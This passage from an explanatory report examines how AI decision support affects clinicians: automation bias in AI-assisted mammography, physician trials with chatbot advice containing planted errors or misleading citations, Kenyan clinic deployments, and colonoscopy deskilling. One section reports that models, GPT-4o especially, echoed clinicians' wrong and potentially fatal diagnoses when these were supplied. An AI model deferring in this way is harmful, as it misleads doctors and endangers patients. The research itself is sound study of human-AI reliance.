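An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had a more favourable result with 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions. AI improved their detection of cancer and helped them focus more of their attention on suspicious areas, according to RSNA (2025). The two studies are consistent if marks draw attention towards some areas and away from others, which would help radiologists find cancers the software has marked but make them more likely to miss those it hasn't.

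### How many more cancers both would miss

Suppose that 100 women have breast cancer and the software fails to mark 10 of them. This is a realistic figure for cancers that screening can find. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an older version of one product gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The number that both the software and the reader miss is:

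*missed by both = cancers the software misses × share of those that the reader misses*

Readers in the NHS study missed 29% of such cancers when they worked alone, and 61% with AI:

- **Reader working alone:** 10 × 0.29 = about 3
- **Reader with AI:** 10 × 0.61 = about 6

Three more women are therefore wrongly told they don't have cancer. If the developer improved the software so that it missed only 5 cancers, and the readers stayed the same, the two together would miss about 3 (5 × 0.61), so the improvement would only make up for the readers' reduced vigilance.

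But the software also marks the other 90 cancers, and readers working alone would miss some of those. The figures for these 90 are invented.

| | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the software doesn't mark | 3 | 6 |
| 90 cancers that the software marks | 23 | 14 |
| All 100 cancers | 26 | 20 |

With AI, readers miss six fewer cancers overall, even though they miss twice as many of the cancers it doesn't mark. The totals are close to those in a large trial.

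### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

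Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
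| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false positives hardly changed (772 compared with 765). This is much stronger evidence than the reader studies because it comes from a randomized trial of real screening.

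The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers designed it to do, but does not establish a decrease.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of this gap. Otherwise, most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have caused harm later, so finding them early is a benefit, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, and the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers did not increase, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast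 cancer.

### How both results can be true

The NHS result concerns the cancers that the software missed, while MASAI's headline results cover all cancers. As the table of 100 cancers shows, AI can make readers worse at finding the cancers it misses and still increase the total they find. The test set also contained far more of the software's failures than radiologists see in practice.

MASAI's design probably helped too. The software hid its marks at first, and the researchers told radiologists to turn them on only at the end of each reading, so radiologists had to search the image themselves before they knew where the software had found something. They also overruled it often, recalling only 38.9% of women in the highest-risk group despite instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

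However, the radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and Hernström and colleagues wanted it to create a "beneficial bias" by making them less suspicious of low-risk mammograms and more suspicious of high-risk ones. This relies on the same shift of attention that causes complacency. It works well on average because the scores are usually right, but if a woman's cancer gets a low score, the radiologist is more likely to miss it, and only one radiologist reads her mammogram instead of two.

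In principle, removing the second radiologist should mean that some cancers are missed. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened than single reading. In the MASAI trial, only one radiologist read the mammograms of about 92% of women in the AI group, yet 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women were found than in the control group. The benefit of AI therefore outweighed both this loss and any effect of complacency.

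### What the trial average hides

An average improvement can hide worse results for some patients. In MASAI, screening detected more cancers of most types in the AI group but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. A difference this small could easily be chance, although a Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software gives these cancers low scores, but an earlier study didn't support that explanation.

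Results for other subgroups were good. For example, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. But dividing women by age or breast density doesn't reveal complacency. To find it, researchers would have to check whether radiologists in the AI group found fewer of the cancers with low AI scores. MASAI couldn't make this comparison directly because the software didn't analyse the standard group's mammograms, but researchers could run it on them now. If standard screening found 60% of the low-scoring cancers and screening with AI found 40%, the difference would measure the harm to those women, though it would combine the effects of complacency and of having only one reader.

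The interval cancers alone can't show how complacency affected the readers, because no radiologist could have seen some of them at screening. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers from another type of breast imaging. Radiologists who knew the diagnosis judged that 41% had not been visible at screening and that 17% were clear misses. The AI had marked the right place in 35% of the cases and the wrong place in 24%. If about a sixth of the interval cancers in MASAI's AI group were clear misses, that would be 14 women among 53,043, too few to measure the effect of complacency.

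It is also unclear how far MASAI's results apply elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, supports higher detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. These make the benefit more likely to be real, but a hospital that shows the marks from the start, or uses a less accurate product, may not get the same result.

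### Whether vigilance changes over months of use

The benefit of AI may have grown during the 20 months of the MASAI trial. AI increased detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% over the whole trial. Subtracting the first group from the total gives about 7 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without it among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had got used to the software and perhaps come to trust it more. Chance probably played a part too, because detection in the standard group fell from 5.1 to about 4.5 per 1,000, even though radiologists read those mammograms without AI. However, the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, so working with AI in some sessions may also have affected how they read without it.

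The results give no sign that overall performance got worse, but they don't rule out growing complacency. Greater trust would lead radiologists to accept more of the software's correct marks, but also to check unmarked mammograms less carefully. As long as the software marks most cancers, total detection could rise even as radiologists catch fewer of the ones it misses.

No published study appears to have followed the same mammogram readers for months and measured how many of the software's misses they caught. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, average reading time fell during the session, but the radiologists may only have been getting used to the task. AuntMinnie reports that Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, in an editorial on the NHS study, called for research on how people's use of AI changes during real deployment. The claim that complacency in mammography grows over time therefore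 rests mainly on research in other fields.

A screening programme could test whether complacency grows by adding old mammograms with known cancers that the software had missed to the radiologists' normal work. If 16 radiologists each read six such cases at the start and six different ones a year later, the programme would have 96 readings each time, roughly enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 50%. Waiting for new cancers that the software misses would take much longer, since each radiologist might see only about three a year. The programme would need to remove the test cases before they affected anyone's care. It would also need to tell the radiologists in general terms that such cases exist, which might make them more careful.

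In a second editorial, which Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to good software may not notice when an update makes it worse. She advises each institution to test its software regularly on a separate set of local cases. This would detect drift in the software, but it wouldn't show whether the radiologists had become less vigilant.

### Ways to keep readers searching

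Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which suggests that changing the workflow is a better safeguard than warning readers. Hiding the marks until the end of the reading, as MASAI did, is easy to implement and was part of a successful trial, although nobody has tested how much of the trial's benefit came from hiding them.

A hospital could also lower the software's threshold so that it leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but this would produce more false marks and slow radiologists down. In the NHS study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Too many false marks could also lead radiologists to ignore them, as may have happened with older CADe.

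The strongest protection is to hide the AI's output from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had thought it normal. This worked better than ordinary double reading. Since the radiologists didn't know whether the software had flagged a mammogram, they couldn't take the absence of a flag as reassurance. But the arrangement still requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, so it loses most of the workload reduction that makes AI attractive to understaffed screening programmes.

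## Wrong advice from diagnostic models and chatbots: trials with physicians

A chatbot's written diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but a physician has to work through the case to know whether the diagnosis is right. In recent trials with written test cases, physicians generally did better with a language model than without one. But wrong advice misled many of them, including some who had 20 hours of training in AI and some who could read the sources the model cited. When clinics in Kenya used a model to check clinicians' work on real patients, the more common problem was that clinicians didn't follow good advice.

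### Why a written diagnosis is hard to check

Suppose a 60-year-old woman is short of breath, and a chatbot suggests pneumonia because she has a fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray. All three findings are in her record, so a doctor who checks the answer against the record finds no mistake. But the chatbot left out her swollen calf and recent long flight, which make a blood clot in the lung a serious possibility. To notice the omission, the doctor has to ask what else could cause her symptoms and which findings would tell the possibilities apart, and that is most of the work of diagnosis. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis.

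Omissions like this one may be the most dangerous errors in written advice, because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases in which primary care doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the model didn't recommend. Following the advice was still safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

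The problem in the first prominent trial of a chatbot for diagnosis was instead that physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians a set of difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions, but did not test either explanation.

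GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later research has not supported the finding that chatbots don't help physicians. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite reviews in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though the benefit varied widely. The gap between assisted physicians and the model alone has persisted. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians access to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than GPT-4. Access improved their treatment plans, but the physicians left out many of the model's good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

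### Planted errors and trained physicians

Hospitals often respond to the risk of wrong advice by training their staff. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained physicians in Pakistan would still follow a chatbot's mistakes. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

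*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The average reasoning score covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the drop there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

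Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the training helped. The average loss of 14 points could be half of what untrained physicians would have lost, or the same.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to automation bias. If the physicians would have scored 75% on their own, the planted errors would have lowered their score by only about 2 points, and the rest of the gap would be due to the correct advice that helped the other group. Half of the recommendations in the treatment group were also wrong, far more than a physician would normally see. The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course doesn't fully protect physicians from automation bias, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot will mislead them in practice.

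This weakness may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can catch a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, sometimes with predictions from a systematically biased model, which makes the same mistake for a class of patients, such as diagnosing pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When an explanation accompanied the biased prediction, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

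The explanations in that study were visual. Highlighting the lower part of the right lung shows the clinician where the evidence for the prediction supposedly lies, but pneumonia and fluid from heart failure can both appear there, so the clinician still has to decide between them. Sánchez adds that such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

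Language models can explain their answers in words, which might make their errors easier to find. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no help | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
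|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. More of the benefit probably came from cases where GPT-4 was right, which were also slightly more common with step-by-step reasoning (80%, versus 75% with the bare answer).

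The result for lists is surprising, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. A list with a short justification for each entry may look as if someone has already weighed the alternatives. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, so the cases may explain some of the difference.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of this benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased, and further analysis by the model did not restore it.

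### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some medical chatbots, such as OpenEvidence, link their answers to published sources so that physicians can verify them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use such links. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, in three steps:

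1. The physician answered without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right, 23 changed from right to wrong, 498 stayed right, and 105 stayed wrong.

A better average could hide a growing tendency to accept bad advice, so Chanda and colleagues also calculated two reliance rates. Each uses only the answers for which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

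*relative AI reliance = times the physician switched to CORA's right answer ÷ times CORA was right and the physician was at first wrong*

*relative self-reliance = times the physician kept a right answer ÷ times CORA was wrong and the physician was at first right*

Ideally both rates would be 100%. A physician who always accepted CORA's answer would have an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of 0%, and one who never changed an answer would have the reverse. The physicians' actual AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171) and their self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48), so they neither always accepted CORA's answers nor always kept their own. But the rates differed greatly depending on whether a physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

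| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but they almost always resisted the wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it.

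A cited passage can be on the right subject without supporting the answer. Suppose a physician asks a model how to treat rosacea in a pregnant woman, and it recommends the antibiotic doxycycline, citing a guideline that recommends the drug for rosacea. The citation is genuine and the guideline is sound, but the passage doesn't mention pregnancy, during which doctors usually avoid doxycycline. If the physician opens the link to check the answer, they may become more confident in the wrong recommendation.

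Trusting the citations was still generally reasonable. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But physicians are least likely to catch the errors in answers that the citations seem to support.

The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The study also doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to give in, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the text. To test whether the citations had this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to see the same answers with good citations, irrelevant citations or none.

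Chanda and colleagues also note that physicians may have improved simply because they looked at each question twice. This effect seems to have been small. In their data, there were 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, and no physician corrected the answer on the second look, although these may just have been the hardest questions.

In the same counts, physicians missed more correct answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and abandoned a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%. That score isn't a good argument for copying, because a multiple-choice test counts all errors equally, while some errors harm patients more than others. But a hospital that responded to the study by telling physicians to distrust chatbots could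 easily make their diagnoses worse.

### Whether the AI or the physician should answer first

Seeing the AI's answer first may shape how a physician reads a case, while writing down her own answer first gives her something to compare it with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using 70 American physicians, the same kind of written cases as in Goh's trial and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. After the physician and the system had each given an opinion, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

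Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The 3-point difference between seeing the AI's opinion first and seeing it second could be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Reading the AI's opinion after answering lowered scores for these decisions in 8% of cases.

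The trial can't show whether asking the AI first protects physicians better against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers. The result seems to favour asking it first, but when a model is usually right, anything that makes physicians follow it more closely will raise their scores.

Having physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't guarantee that they will resist wrong advice either. All of Chanda's physicians recorded their own answer before they saw CORA's, and they still abandoned most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The clearest advantage of recording a first answer is that a hospital can compare it with the final one and count how often the AI corrects its physicians and how often it misleads them.

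An AI's second opinion is also less independent if the AI has been given the physician's answer. In Everett's trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the system to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of cases, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not been given the physician's answer. A physician may take such a list as confirmation when it partly repeats what they wrote.

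Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a physician's errors affect the diagnoses that models give. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, each accompanied by a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the correct one. On average, the models were 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis than when they saw the case without the list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal.

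Newer models with more time to reason were generally harder to mislead, so this problem may shrink. When Lopez and colleagues told three newer models that the clinician was uncertain, the models recovered the lost accuracy. A simpler precaution is for the physician to write down her answer, give the model only the facts of the case, and then compare the two answers. This keeps both opinions independent, though it takes longer than just asking the chatbot.

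### Showing uncertainty

Physicians can't check every answer thoroughly, so it would help to know which ones most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of this idea with 72 physicians who had AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families.

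Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings are one of the few safeguards that have worked against deliberately wrong advice in a randomised trial. They are also easier to use than a long explanation because they direct physicians' attention to the cases where it is most likely to matter.

The benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers by hand, so the other three models were unlikely to share them. When a mistake arises naturally, models trained on much of the same medical text may also make it and give it a green light. A physician would then have even less reason to question the answer, as with a misleading citation.

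### From written cases to clinics in Kenya

All of these trials used written cases, with the relevant facts already collected and no patient waiting. The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o and reads the clinician's notes in the background. It shows a green tick for no problems, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician therefore always makes a decision before seeing the AI's feedback, and usually gets comments only when the tool finds a problem with that decision.

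*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had AI Consult, a decision-support tool, with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

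Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The reviewers could judge only what the clinician had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. Errors in recording the patient's history fell the most, by 32%. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

The way Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They clicked it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version checks every visit automatically, and its effect grew after Penda began actively promoting it. A clinic that only installs the software may not get the same results.

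Researchers outside Penda and OpenAI then led a randomised trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult for 12 weeks (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
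| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit to patients, and any benefit within two weeks is probably modest. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, and attributed none of the deaths or admissions to the tool.

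Two weeks is too short to reveal some of the errors that matter most. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The infant might have seemed well 14 days later even if she had missed the defect.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 918 to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. There were too few unsafe alerts to show much about how often clinicians would follow dangerous advice, but the results suggest that under-reliance was the larger problem in these clinics. Timing is one likely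 reason, since Korom and colleagues found in early tests that clinicians were reluctant to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese trial that looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI's conclusions. Patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist, who received its report with a suggested diagnosis. Consultations were 29% shorter than without the chatbot. The researchers could not distinguish the specialists' notes in the two groups, and took this as strong evidence against direct copying. The evidence is weaker than that, because the chatbot's diagnosis usually matched the specialist's, and a doctor's notes look the same if she copies a diagnosis she would have made anyway.

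Over the course of the first Penda study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid the errors before the tool flagged them. That would be encouraging, since complacency would have the opposite effect. But clinicians may also have learned what the software checks, such as a full set of vital signs, and recorded it more reliably without reasoning any better about the patient.

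Neither Penda study lasted long enough to show whether clinicians will start to accept a green tick without thinking the case through themselves. Penda could test this by running AI Consult without showing clinicians its alerts at a few randomly chosen clinics for a week each year. The share of visits that would have triggered a red alert should stay near 35% if clinicians have learned from the tool, and rise if they have begun to leave the checking to it.

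## Does AI use erode skill? The colonoscopy studies

Relying on AI may also make clinicians worse at a task when the software is off, an effect called deskilling. Researchers have tested this most directly in colonoscopy. In 2025, a Polish study reported that after clinics began using AI, their experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. The Polish result justifies further research, but it is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill, because a change in patients or a drop in effort could also explain it.

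### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Removing adenomas can prevent cancer, and patients of endoscopists with a high ADR are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. The ADR is convenient for studying deskilling because a clinic can switch the AI off for a day and measure how often its doctors find adenomas without it.

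But the ADR also depends on how many patients have an adenoma. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have one and the endoscopist detects adenomas in 30 of those patients, which gives an ADR of 30%. If only 32 of the next 100 patients have an adenoma and she is as good as before, she detects adenomas in 24 of them, and her ADR drops to 24%.

Unassisted skill still matters in a clinic where the AI is always on. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the endoscopist has to look behind the folds of the colon. She also has to notice growths that the software misses.

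### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

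| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with an adenoma or cancer found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unassisted ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the old rate had continued, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). This is only weak reassurance, because the endoscopists found about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to rule out a substantial change.

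The decline was also very uneven. The five female endoscopists' ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Nobody has explained this, but their patients or schedules may have changed.

### Other explanations for the decline

The most serious alternative explanation is that the patients were different. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the centres introduced AI. The centres used the freed capacity to see more people from the waiting list, and diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas.

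Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. But they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) therefore says that differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

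A randomised trial of the same product had found that it raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients had stayed the same and the endoscopists had searched as before, the ADR with AI should therefore have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the same endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A loss of unassisted skill doesn't easily explain this, because the endoscopists had the software to help them. The results are consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, which would lower both rates but leave the rate with AI higher.

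The steady number of advanced adenomas suggests that the patients were not healthier, since healthier patients should have had fewer of those too. Both pieces of evidence are weak, because the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% and the lack of change in advanced adenomas could each be due to chance.

Workload is another possibility. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the colon while withdrawing the scope, so they couldn't check whether examinations became shorter. However, the doubling probably overstates the extra work, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies,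 and many of the additional ones may have replaced screening colonoscopies that stopped in January.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The results by centre, some of them calculated from the study's counts, fit this pattern:

| Centre | Before AI | After, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
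| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

The ADR fell most at the centres where it started highest, and regression to the mean can explain why those centres declined more than others. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the decline in the average, because it should also have raised the ADR at the centres that started lowest, and the ADR fell slightly there too.

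Sánchez adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible causes. A comparison with a few similar Polish clinics without AI would have helped test nearly all of these explanations. If their ADR had also fallen after the screening programme stopped, AI would be an unlikely cause.

### Lost ability or less effort

Even if AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. They had used AI in an average of only about 40 to 60 colonoscopies each, after thousands without it. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

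Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly use decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it, which is closer to a change in effort than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for the AI's box to appear might also search less when the AI is off, which would be a lasting form of automation complacency.

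The difference matters for patients because a clinic can correct a lapse in effort more easily than a loss of ability. If endoscopists are searching too little, the clinic could show them their results from AI-free days or remind them that the software is off. Endoscopists who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma in plain view need practice, and may not realise that they need it.

In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. This could be a good trade as long as the AI works. But van de Sande and colleagues go too far in saying that the Polish study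 shows this reallocation already happening, because Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether the endoscopists got better at anything else.

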